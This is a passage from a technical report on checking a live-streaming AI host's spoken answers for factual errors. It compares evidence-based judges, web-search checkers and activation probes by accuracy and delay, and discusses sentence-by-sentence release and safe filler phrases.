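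Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, measured speed as well as accuracy. They gave several open models the same evidence for 300 real claims and asked for one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims and took 46 seconds per claim, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156 and took 123 seconds per claim.

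The larger model did worse because it more often gave no decision. Of the 105 claims that the evidence supported, the smaller model recognised 72 and the larger 44. On air, the larger model would have stopped more than half of these supported claims. Running the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196 but took 192 seconds.

These were compressed models sharing one machine, so a commercial service would be much faster and leading models would probably be more accurate. *EvidenT* (2026) gives an idea of how much time one more model call can add in an office assistant. A first call copies out the relevant passages, a program discards text that doesn't match the source, and a second call writes the answer from what remains. The average time rose from about 10 seconds to 12. The second call therefore works only from real quotations, though it can still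 distort them.

### Checkers that run new searches

Both kinds of checker above depend on the evidence they receive. A checker that runs its own search can find evidence the host's search missed, or a newer source that contradicts the index, but it is the slowest option.

VeriScore, a tool for scoring long answers, takes longer to run its model calls than to search the web. For an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, it makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 web searches and 23 model calls to judge the results. Rajendhran and colleagues measured 21.4 seconds for the searches and 83.0 for the model calls. Their faster version, VeriFastScore, searches once per sentence and then uses one trained model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass. It takes 23 seconds in total, 13.5 for the searches and 9.5 for the model.

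VeriFastScore saves time but loses some accuracy. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of claims, gave a different verdict on about 18%, and overlooked 15%. A manual review of 21 answers found that it had missed claims in 29% of them. Rajendhran and colleagues themselves consider it poorly suited to real-time use.

But a live host's answers are much shorter. If the time shrank in proportion, an answer of two sentences and four claims would need about 1.9 seconds for searching (13.5 × 2/14) and 1.7 seconds for the rest (9.5 × 4/23), or 3.6 seconds in all. This estimate is optimistic because some of the work takes the same time regardless of the answer's length, but a search-based check seems conceivable on a stream that can wait ten seconds.

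Different claims need different checks. A claim about a total might need a calculator, while one about a person might need a web search. *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, which trains a small model to plan its own checks. A second component scores each plan before it runs and sends weak ones back for revision. Bao and colleagues report that LEAP outperformed fixed procedures on three datasets, but the planning adds steps.

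More searching can also fail to improve accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a judge got 50 of 100 claims right in a median of 38 seconds. Allowing it one further search and a second verdict raised the median time to 104 seconds but did not change the correctness of any verdict.

| Checker | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Small verifier (Liu, He and colleagues) | F1 of 77% on short documents | 0.02–0.07 s per answer |
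| 9B judge (Pavlíček and colleagues) | 62% of verdicts correct | 46 s per claim |
| 27B judge (Pavlíček and colleagues) | 52% of verdicts correct | 123 s per claim |
| VeriFastScore (Rajendhran and colleagues) | Matches VeriScore on 66% of claims | 23 s per long answer |
| Distilled WikiChat (Semnani and colleagues) | 91% of final claims supported | 7.6 s per reply, including writing it |

The tests, machines and accuracy measures all differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the checkers by accuracy. The gap in speed is too large to be due to hardware alone. A small verifier can run on every sentence, while the other methods take seconds, during which the host has to keep talking.

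### What misses and false alarms add up to

Suppose a host drafts 1,000 answers, and 100 of them contain a falsehood. The checker catches 80% of those and wrongly stops 10% of the rest.

| | Stopped | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| False drafts (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Sound drafts (900) | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 170 | 830 |

Of the 830 answers that viewers hear, 20 are false, or 2.4%, compared with 10% without the checker. But 90 of the 170 drafts it stopped, more than half, were fine. An operator who reads through the stopped drafts may therefore be tempted to switch the checker off.

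The temptation grows as the host makes fewer errors. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were false, the same checker would stop 16 of them and 98 accurate ones, so 86% of its alarms would be false, even though it works as well as before.

Now suppose that 30 of the original 100 errors come from a stale index, and that the checker reads the same index. Those 30 drafts match their evidence, so they all pass. The checker catches 80% of the other 70, which is 56, and 44 false answers go out. The share of false answers on air is then

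44 ÷ (44 + 810) = 5.2%

That is more than twice the earlier figure, and the difference would not appear in the checker's logs. A better checker would not help much, because even one that caught every error detectable from its evidence would leave the 30 stale answers.

The measured error rates give a sense of how much the choice of checker matters. Applied to the same 1,000 drafts, without the stale index, they would produce these results:

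| Checker | False answers spoken | Sound answers stopped | False share on air |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, Toshiba test | 69 | 24 | 7.3% |
| Logic-based checker, Toshiba test | 49 | 182 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge | 14 | 165 | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B judge | 2 | 423 | 0.4% |

The last two rows use rates for single claims with planted errors, so they apply only to drafts with one claim and probably overstate the judges' accuracy. False alarms are more likely in longer answers. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of sound claims and one rejection stops the draft, a sound draft with four claims has a 34% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.9⁴). To keep false alarms at 10% of such drafts, the rate per claim has to be about 2.6%. Cutting only the rejected claim, as in the face cream example, avoids much of this loss.

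### Why checkers pass false claims and stop true ones

The writer and the checker often share their sources, and the stale index is one case of this. WikiChat runs a new search for each claim, but only in Wikipedia, so a claim based on a mistake there would pass the check. Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, built a chatbot that asks for donations to Save the Children and checks its claims against the charity's own website. This works well against invented claims, but it can't test the charity's statement that it has saved more than a billion children, because the only evidence is the charity's word. For claims that matter, at least one source should come from someone other than the seller or the candidate.

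Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the conditions that make it true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One common method reduces this to "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the date and the exclusion into separate claims. A checker with a figure that includes the overseas departments would reject the correct statement. TriQua keeps such conditions attached to the main claim, so the checker can mark just the date as wrong.

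Splitting can also produce a claim that was not in the answer. In an example from Rajendhran and colleagues, an answer about the hazards of rainforests included unpredictable weather that can cause sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and found no support for it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, since the noise it adds can outweigh the gain in precision. For a live host that answers in one or two sentences, checking each whole sentence may work just as well and is worth testing.

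A checker can be too strict or too lenient with numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), one judge frequently marked claims false because they rounded a figure, and the researchers had to tell it to allow small differences. A host rounds constantly, because "about 20 dollars" is easier to say than "$19.99". But allowing for rounding is dangerous with deadlines, where a single day matters. Ordinary code can compare prices, dates and totals, using rules the operator sets for each. *SoK* reports that VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims with a mathematical solver, accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

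A count of zero accepted false claims should be reported with the number of grounded answers rejected, because a checker that rejects everything also scores zero. One version of Toshiba's logic-based checker flagged every answer in the test because it translated each sentence into logic separately, wrote "Include" in one formula and "Includes" in another, and treated the two as unrelated. Translating similar sentences together fixed most of the problem, but the checker still flagged 30 of 148 grounded answers.

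True claims can mislead when a host combines them. A candidate's avatar might say, "We hired 200 police officers last year. Burglaries fell by a tenth." Both statements could be correct, yet listeners will conclude that the officers caused the fall, even if burglaries fell just as much in the next city. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true. Checking each claim separately can't detect this gap.

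Leaving out a caveat has the same effect. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tests for such omissions by giving a language model all the facts from a news article, along with a selection of them, and asking whether the selection would seriously mislead a reader. A host could ask the same question about its drafts, treating the retrieved passages as the full set of facts. This requires another call to a language model and works only if the passages contain the missing caveat.

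The checker may also make the same mistakes as the writer. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. In their earlier experiment, a single model played separate roles to propose a verdict, argue over the evidence and audit the verdict. Twenty-two wrong verdicts passed the audit, all on claims that the model had also misjudged when working alone.

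Giving a checker different evidence is a more promising way to make it independent than choosing a model from another company. Pavlíček and colleagues found that using an auditor from a different model family did little to reduce the overlap between its errors and the first model's. Two models given the same misleading passage will often misread it in the same way. Methods that rely on the writing model's internal signals have a related weakness, because they can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

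Judges can also be inconsistent. When Pavlíček and colleagues showed one model the same evidence five times in different orders, it gave the same verdict all five times on only 200 of 300 claims. When the relevant evidence was removed, judges and multi-step checkers still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, either from unrelated passages or from memory. An operator testing a checker should include some claims whose evidence is missing, to see whether the checker stops them.

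The last source of error is the repair of the draft. Furumai and colleagues' chatbot had invented a girl named Maria whom the charity had rescued from poverty. The software found no support for the story, searched for a real one with the same purpose, and replaced Maria with two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen. It then rewrote the whole reply, because a later sentence still referred to "children like Maria" and would have contradicted the new story.

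But a rewrite can contain new errors. According to research that Pavlíček and colleagues review, a model that revises its answer without outside feedback changes right answers to wrong ones at least as often as it corrects wrong ones. In the face cream example, a rewrite meant to be helpful might add that the full ingredient list is on the website, when nobody has checked that it is. Cutting a claim is safer than rewriting it, as long as the cut doesn't remove a condition, such as when the sale ends. Any rewritten text should go through the check again, which at least doubles the checking time.

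### Checking only the claims that could do harm

Since checks take time and block some good answers, an operator might check only high-stakes claims, such as prices, voting deadlines, medical advice, and accusations against named people. A wrong registration deadline does more harm than a wrong description of a cream's texture because it can keep someone from voting. These claims are also often the easiest to check because they contain a figure or date that code can compare with an official record.

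A checker that examines only drafts with high-stakes claims can wrongly stop far fewer sound answers. Suppose that 30% of the 900 sound drafts in the earlier example contain such a claim. If the checker wrongly stops 10% of those, it stops 27 sound answers instead of 90. The slow checks also become practical, because they run on fewer than a third of the sound drafts.

One argument against checking only high-stakes claims is that a program has to select them, and it will make mistakes. If 40 of 100 false drafts contain a high-stakes error, the selector recognises 90% of them and the checker catches 80% of those, then about 29 are stopped and 11 go on air. The 60 drafts with supposedly minor errors also go on air, making 71 false answers, compared with 20 if every draft were checked.

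Some of those minor errors will matter. A cream wrongly described as "fragrance-free" could harm a viewer with an allergy, even though the phrase sounds like sales talk. A selector that focuses on the viewer's question could also skip false details that nobody asked about, like those Full Fact recorded. Pranksters could learn which subjects the checker ignores and ask about those.

A small verifier takes a few hundredths of a second, so there is little reason to exempt any sentence from it, provided the operator sets its threshold to avoid constant false alarms. The slower judge and the independent search can be reserved for high-stakes claims. The operator should define these broadly, including anything a viewer might act on before the host can correct it.

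## Detecting errors while the answer is being written

The checks described so far compare finished text with evidence. Another kind of detector scores each word as the model writes it, looking for signs that the model is guessing, so it doesn't have to wait for a search. The richest source of these signs is the model's internal activations, the thousands of numbers it computes to choose each word. These numbers tend to differ between when the model recalls a fact it has learned well and when it makes up a name.

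Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors on these activations to target names, dates, citations and similar details. A detector can flag a name at once because it starts and stops at definite words, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of its sentence.

### Labelling invented names, dates and citations

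The researchers assembled more than 20,000 questions that invite specific detail about subjects such as famous people, court cases and research topics, and put samples of them to five open models. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out each name, date, figure and citation in the answers and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".

The researchers counted the last two labels as invented, so the detector learns to flag true facts that a web search can't confirm. This could be a problem for a small shop or a local candidate with little about them online.

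The labels have other flaws. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left alone.

### Reading the activations

The detector itself, called a probe, is very small. For each token *i* it takes the list of activations **h** from a layer near the end of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

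pᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b)

The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights **w** and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. A name or date takes the highest score among its tokens, because the error in "born in 2002" may be only in the last two digits.

A stronger version also trains small additions to the language model, called LoRA adapters, which make the signal easier to read but change what the model writes. With unrestrained adapters, the smaller Llama model's answers won only 36% of comparisons with the original model's. When the researchers penalised departures from the original's word choices, the win rate rose to 53%, and detection was almost as good.

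Obeso and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, and other work supports this. *ROM* (2026) runs a similar detector at every token to stop models from reasoning for too long, and calculates that the detector increases the data read from memory at each step by about 0.4% to 0.6%. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) found that its probes take little time compared with the 4.3 seconds spent writing, and notes that the score for a token is available before the system commits to that token.

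### What a score of 0.90 means

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model made by Meta, the stronger probe had an AUC of 0.90. This means that, given a random invented detail and a random genuine one, the probe scores the invented one higher about 90% of the time. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.50. The share of the probe's alarms that are correct can be higher or lower than 90%, depending on the threshold for raising an alarm and how often the model makes things up.

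The last column below is more useful to an operator because it shows how many invented details each method caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones.

| Method | AUC | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The first three methods measure uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the word it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread probability across many words. Semantic entropy is slower because it requires extra text. In this test, the model wrote ten alternative continuations from the same point, GPT-4.1 grouped them by meaning, and the score measured how much the meanings varied. Semantic entropy still caught far fewer invented details than a probe that needs no extra text.

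Asking the two Llama models whether a sentence in their long answers contained a hallucination also worked badly, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

The probe with adapters did even better on short trivia answers, where it reached 0.98 and caught 95% of wrong answers at the same false alarm rate. A live host's replies are also short, but the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removed the questions it got right only some of the time, which a host's viewers will also ask.

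### Stopping when the score is high

The researchers also tried acting on the score. They gave Llama-3.3-70B questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and made the system stop and abstain whenever any token scored above 0.5. Their percentages work out as follows for every 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

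The probe stopped about 45 wrong answers and about 12 right ones, or roughly four wrong answers for each right one. The ratio was this favorable only because the model was wrong so often to begin with. The probe stopped 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. If the same proportions held for the host in the previous section, which drafts 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the probe would stop 83 wrong answers and 492 right ones, or about six right answers for each wrong one. Of the answers the host still gave, 4% would be wrong.

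A host working in a subject it handles well would probably do better than this, because the model would be more confident in its correct answers. Obeso and colleagues still consider losing about half the correct answers impractical for real use. Raising the threshold would keep more correct answers but also let more errors through.

### Comparing each new word with the passages

The study tested what models say from memory, but a live host is supposed to answer from retrieved passages. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested one of the published probes on three sets of document-based answers. The probe scored between 0.70 and 0.76 in separating unsupported tokens from supported ones, well below its results on world knowledge.

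Their own system builds the detector into the model and trains both together. The training questions are about facts dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the older models in the study to have learned, and about half come with passages that don't contain the answer. The model therefore has to rely on the passages or decline. The detector scored 0.93 on new questions of this type, 0.90 on RAGTruth, a widely used collection, and 0.77 on a third set. It adds only 3.7 million parameters and scores tokens as the model writes them.

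The training also reduced the share of Llama-2-7B's own answers that contained unsupported content, from 57% to 13%. The share for Qwen3-4B, a newer model, fell from 5.6% to 3.6%, so a builder with an up-to-date model has less to gain.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. An open model reads the answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once without. A word's activations should change noticeably between the two readings if it came from the passages, and less if the writer made it up. The system also allows for words that depend on the passages indirectly, through an earlier part of the answer. On RAGTruth questions, it scored 0.92 to 0.94 for individual tokens.

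The published system examines completed answers because its last step smooths each score using the words before and after it. In one test, removing that step lowered the system's overall score only from 0.94 to 0.92. The remaining steps use only the words written so far, so a live version seems feasible, but the second reading would add work, and the paper gives no figure for the delay.

### When the model runs on someone else's servers

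A probe needs the model's activations, which companies that offer models over the internet seldom provide. AI Anno used OpenAI's GPT-4, so its developers could not have attached a probe. Ottilie's maker runs it on a rented machine and could attach one.

A second, open model can get around this by reading what the hosted model wrote. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give an open model the passages, the question and the answer, and apply a probe to its activations as it reads. The check is quick because the second model writes nothing. On an A100 processor, it took an average of 60 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter model and 198 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter one. Either would fit in the 415 milliseconds that Ottilie's laboratory version had to spare.

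The AUC was 0.88 with the small reader and 0.89 with the large one, so the small one is the better choice for a live host. Asking the same readers directly whether the answer was supported gave AUCs between 0.42 and 0.73. LettuceDetect, a small program, marks unsupported words from the text alone in 53 to 81 milliseconds. Averaging its score with the large reader's raised the AUC to 0.92. Running LettuceDetect and the large reader at the same time would take roughly a quarter of a second.

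This probe gives one score for a whole answer. A live host could apply it to each finished sentence, but the researchers did not test that. The probe is also sensitive to the reader's numerical precision. When the researchers accidentally used different precision in training and operation, the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Ottilie's streaming model is a compressed version, so anyone adding a probe would have to train the probe on that version.

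### How many words get out before the alarm

AUC doesn't show how quickly a detector reacts. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured this with detectors that need no access to the writing model's activations. The best of them keeps a running total of evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + evidenceₜ)

The detector keeps a running total that rises with each suspicious token and falls with each one that looks correct, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the best detectors reacted 11 to 13 tokens after an error began, which is eight to ten words or three to four seconds of speech.

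But they caught fewer than a third of the errors at that setting. If a missed error counts as lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. False alarms would also be a problem, because Ottilie's replies can run to 100 tokens, and a reply of that length would set off about one on average. Itkin calculates that an ideal detector using the same clues would need only 1.3 tokens to detect an error, and suggests that activations might supply better clues.

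Detectors that can use the words after an error have an advantage that a live system lacks. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026), a detector that read in both directions scored 0.84, while one that read only forwards scored 0.80.

If a host sends text to the voice one whole sentence at a time, an alarm that comes after an error can still stop the sentence before the voice speaks it, as long as the error came early in the sentence. If the date in "The sale ends on 31 March" is wrong, the error is in the last two words, so the alarm would come too late unless the host held the text back longer. Once the voice has begun the sentence, the alarm can only cut it off.

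Predicting that an answer will go wrong somewhere is easier than finding the exact word where it does. *DRIFT* (2026) scored answers to multi-step questions while a model was still writing them. Its AUC was only 4.9 points lower with the first 5% of the answer than with all of it. A host could use this early warning to start a slower check while the model writes the rest of the draft.

### Confident errors, new subjects and new languages

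Like the evidence-based checkers, these detectors usually fail to flag an outdated price. The model assigns high probability to a price it copies from a passage, so an uncertainty score stays low, and a detector that compares the answer's words with the passages finds the price there.

RAGognizer uses the passages as its standard, even when they contradict what the model learned in training. Its AUC was 0.94 in those cases and 0.96 when the passages and the training agreed.

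Uncertainty scores also miss errors that a model states confidently from memory. Probes trained on names and dates miss another kind of error, in which every name is real but the connection between them is false, as in the answer that told Ruiz to appeal against Ward's sentence.

A detection threshold set on one subject may not work on another. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to science questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds set on the error-prone subjects scored an F1 of only 0.06 on common-sense questions. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their best single probe had an F1 of 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on the two models that made errors in roughly 10% of answers. An operator who moves a detector to a host that is usually right should expect a similar drop in F1 and set the threshold using that host's own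 drafts.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors using activations did little better than chance outside the data they were trained on. *HACK* (2025) found losses of less than 5%, but it tested a change in how the prompts were set up, which is easier to handle than a new subject, and looked only at errors that models made despite knowing the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also have trouble with long inputs and conversations with many turns. A stream that runs for hours could easily produce both.

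Detectors also perform worse when the language changes. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) moved detectors between English and Arabic, and results worsened for all six models they tested, some much more than others. The models gave systematically lower probabilities to Arabic tokens, so a threshold set in English could wrongly flag ordinary Arabic as guessing. The researchers had to rescale the measurements for each language.

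### Alone, as a trigger, or not at all

A word-level detector can work alone when skipping an answer does little harm. On a busy stream, for example, the software can drop a flagged draft and take the next question. The detector can also work alone for small talk, where there may be no document to check against. It shouldn't be the only protection for high-stakes claims, because it would miss confident errors.

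Using the detector to trigger a slower check wastes fewer good answers. Take the 1,000 drafts again, and suppose that each contains one name or date. At the setting that catches 72% of invented details, the probe flags 72 false drafts and 90 sound ones. The slow checker then examines 162 drafts instead of 1,000. If it catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones, these are the results:

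| | Drafts checked slowly | False answers spoken | Sound answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow check on every draft | 1,000 | 20 | 90 |
| Slow check on flagged drafts | 162 | 42 | 9 |

The trigger avoids 84% of the slow checks and keeps most of the good answers, but it lets through twice as many false answers. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more false answers, and a false alarm at this stage adds only a few seconds of checking. High-stakes claims should go to the slow check regardless of their score.

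If both checks are fast, a trigger to decide when to run the second isn't worth adding. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging two detectors' scores for every answer worked better than sending only the uncertain cases from one detector to the other.

Some hosts don't need a word-level detector. If a host reads out prepared answers, or its main risk is an outdated index, the effort is better spent on the documents. The same is true if nobody has labelled test answers in the host's language or subject, because the operator can't choose a threshold without them.

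## Fitting the checks into the time an audience will wait

Small verifiers are almost instant, but a new search or a language model acting as judge adds a second or more. The audience notices the delay only if the host is silent, so the host needs something safe to say while the checks run. After the first few seconds, the host can use an earlier part of the same answer for this.

### Releasing an answer sentence by sentence

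At 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence lasts 4.8 seconds. Suppose the model needs 0.6 seconds to write the next sentence, the checker needs 1.5 and the voice software needs 0.2. The next sentence is ready after 2.3 seconds, while the host is still speaking, so the audience hears no gap. Only the check on the first sentence adds to the wait, because the host starts speaking after 2.3 seconds instead of 0.8.

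These times are realistic on fast equipment. Qiu and colleagues measured 34 milliseconds between tokens, or about half a second for a 12-word sentence. They also reported a speed of 17.5 tokens a second, at which the same sentence would take nearly a full second. Their voice software typically returned its first sound in 219 to 236 milliseconds.

If the software finishes each sentence before starting the next, the speech has no gaps as long as, for every sentence *k* after the first,

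p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ d₁ + … + dₖ₋₁

Here p is the time a sentence takes to write, check and synthesise, and d is the time it takes to say. Spare time from a long sentence carries over to later ones.

A very short opening sentence breaks the condition. "Yes, it does." takes 1.2 seconds to say, so 1.1 seconds of silence follow it. If the same sentence comes second, it causes no gap, because the 12-word sentence before it leaves 2.5 seconds to spare. The sentence buffer that Qiu and colleagues describe holds back anything under ten characters, but it would let "Yes, it does." through, because that has 13. With these times, an opening sentence needs at least six words, so the software should join a shorter one to the next sentence, which adds about 0.6 seconds to the first wait.

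The opposite remedy, cutting long sentences into phrases, works less well here because a phrase often contains no complete claim to check. Huang and colleagues did it to start the audio sooner, but *PredGen* (2025), a method for speeding up voice assistants, doesn't split at commas because the voice software needs more context to get the tone and pace right.

With a 6-second check, each sentence takes 6.8 seconds to prepare, so the host would start after 6.8 seconds and then fall silent for two seconds after every 12-word sentence. Checking several sentences at once would remove these silences, but not the initial wait. The model finishes writing the second sentence at 1.2 seconds, the check ends at 7.2, and the sentence is ready at 7.4, long before the host finishes speaking the first one at 11.6.

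In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) built a system in which a small model judges each new sentence in light of the earlier ones, and a second model rewrites the sentence if it is false. Correcting a wrong answer this way took 3.07 seconds on average, compared with 5.98 seconds when the system waited for the whole answer and rewrote all of it.

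Catching an error early also helps because one false sentence can lead to more. In 26% of the wrong answers in one collection of questions and 49% in another, every sentence from the first false one to the end of the answer was false. These figures seem to include answers in which only the last sentence was false, so they may overstate how often one error leads to another.

The 3.07-second figure is for a version that rewrote answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which barely improved them. On questions with retrieved passages, its factual score fell from 31.7 to 31.1. Using GPT-4o as the rewriter raised the score to 34.0, but Ko and colleagues give no time for it. When GPT-4o rewrote its own answers, they got worse. Cutting a false sentence is safer than rewriting it and takes no time.

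### When a sentence depends on the next one

Suppose the shop's $20 offer on the cream ends on 9 March and covers only one jar per customer. The host drafts "It's $20 until the ninth of March. That's for one jar each." The first sentence matches the product record, so the host says it. If the second sentence fails its check, or the check takes too long, the software drops it, and viewers hear the offer without its limit.

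True sentences can also mislead in combination, like the earlier pair about police officers and burglaries. A checker can't prevent this if it approves the first sentence before the host has generated the second.

The defence that adds the least delay is to instruct the model to put every condition in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Until the ninth of March, one jar per customer costs $20." The software can also hold back any sentence with a price, date or promise until the next sentence has passed its checks.

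For short answers, it may be simplest to wait for the whole draft before checking it. Writing is much faster than speaking, so at 0.6 seconds a sentence, three sentences are complete after 1.8 seconds. If the checker processes all three at once, the host starts speaking at 3.5 seconds instead of 2.3. The extra 1.2 seconds is a small delay on a stream and allows the complete answer to be checked together, but it may be too long on a phone line.

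### Covering the first wait

Ottilie fills the wait with narration, which the model writes slightly ahead of time. If the model falls behind, the software plays one of 195 stored two-line segments. An operator can check narration far more thoroughly than answers, since no viewer is waiting for a particular line. A person could review the stored segments before the broadcast.

Ottilie also reads the viewer's message aloud before answering it, which takes six seconds for a 15-word question. The software already has the first sentence of the reply when the reading starts, so a checker could use those six seconds without making anyone wait longer.

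The host could instead start reading the question aloud as soon as the software picks it, which would also hide the time spent searching and drafting. But once the audience has heard the question, the host can't quietly skip it if the draft fails. The audience may also hear a false claim before the answer can correct it. For example, "Why did the shop withdraw this cream?" implies that the shop withdrew it. The software should therefore check the question for a false premise before the host reads it.

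The third option, which AI Anno used, is a filler, a brief remark such as "Let me look that up." It gains only a second or two, but it also works on the phone because it doesn't require any narration to fall back on.

### How listeners take fillers

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. Fifty-four people talked to nine animated characters in virtual reality, which replied after delays of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character either did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

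The spoken fillers made the characters seem quicker to respond at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds. They did not significantly improve how competent or engaging the characters seemed, or how willing people were to talk to them again. The loading icon had no significant effect on any rating. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the spoken fillers first for future use. Speed still mattered more, as 33 participants chose a character that had taken 6.5 seconds as the one they liked least.

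*Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier research. One study found that people preferred fillers to an equally long silence, another found that fillers made a voice agent seem less intelligent, and a third found that gestures worked better than words. An animated host can use gestures, which contain no claims to check.

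A short wait may even help. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* reports an experiment in which 240 people received answers after 2 to 20 seconds. Those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the AI more favourably than those who waited 2, although the content was identical. This seems to contradict the virtual reality study, but a pause in face-to-face conversation feels different from a wait for a considered answer. Viewers of a stream are in neither situation, because most of them didn't ask the question. Maslych and colleagues cite a study of support chats in which onlookers were more forgiving of slow replies, as long as the conversation felt connected. This is encouraging, but a stream's operator will have to test it on a real audience.

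These experiments measured impressions and did not test whether the fillers were true. Maslych and colleagues mention that listeners to earlier systems rated fillers such as "I've found a flight for you" as more appropriate than silence. A live host that said this would be making an unchecked claim, as would one that replied "Good news!" when asked whether a cream is safe for eczema. If the checker then stopped the answer, the host would have to take back a filler it should not have used.

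A safe filler stays true whatever the host says next, even if it abstains. "Let me look that up" is safe if the software actually searches, but "I'll find out for you" is not, because it promises an answer. An operator can write and record a few dozen safe lines before the broadcast. The six that Maslych and colleagues used would soon irritate the audience of a host that answers hundreds of questions a day.

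*Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small language model to write the opening. The small model starts replying within milliseconds while a large model works on the answer, then adds the large model's information as it arrives. The combined system came within 6.3% of the large model's accuracy. It makes replies more fluent, but recorded fillers are safer because nobody has checked the small model's opening words, and it also rewords what the large model supplies. On a live host, a checker would have to examine the small model's final wording, which takes away much of the speed.

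Fillers don't have to play every time. Inworld, which sells software for voice agents, lets developers set how long to wait for the main model's first text before a filler starts. A second setting limits how long the filler's own model can run, so that it doesn't add delay. On a host with a checker, the first setting should measure the wait for the first approved sentence, since the model's first text may never reach the audience.

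### Starting the search before the question ends

A host that takes spoken questions can start searching while the caller is still talking. *Stream RAG* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to do this. The simpler method sends a new search at fixed intervals as the words come in. When the caller finishes, the software uses the earliest search that found the same top five web pages as a search on the full question. The second method trains the model to search only when it hears something new, and each new search cancels the last.

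The trained version reduced the median time to the first piece of the reply from 5.90 to 5.32 seconds. The slowest tenth of replies took at least 8.47 seconds, down from 9.00. Search time fell by 20.7% with synthetic speech and by 53.4% with recordings of real people. Arora and colleagues attribute the larger saving to silence at the end of the human recordings, which gave the system extra time to search. The simpler version needed no training and saved 10.7%.

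Accuracy rose from 11.1% without any search to 34.2% with early searches, but starting early did not cause the gain, since the same model reached 34.9% after similar training with ordinary searches. An early search can also do harm. In one case the model misheard the start of a question about who founded Rare Beauty, searched for the founder of Red Bull, and did not search again. To train the model to recover from such errors, the researchers included wrong earlier searches in 10% of the training examples. Without these wrong searches, accuracy on written replies fell from 39.8% to 36.5%.

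How much time an early search can save depends on where the important words fall in the question. Galbraith (2026), in *When Does Streaming Tool Use Help?*, measured this for 1,371 questions by running a search after every word. The time that the search can hide behind the rest of the question is

min(L, (n − t) / r)

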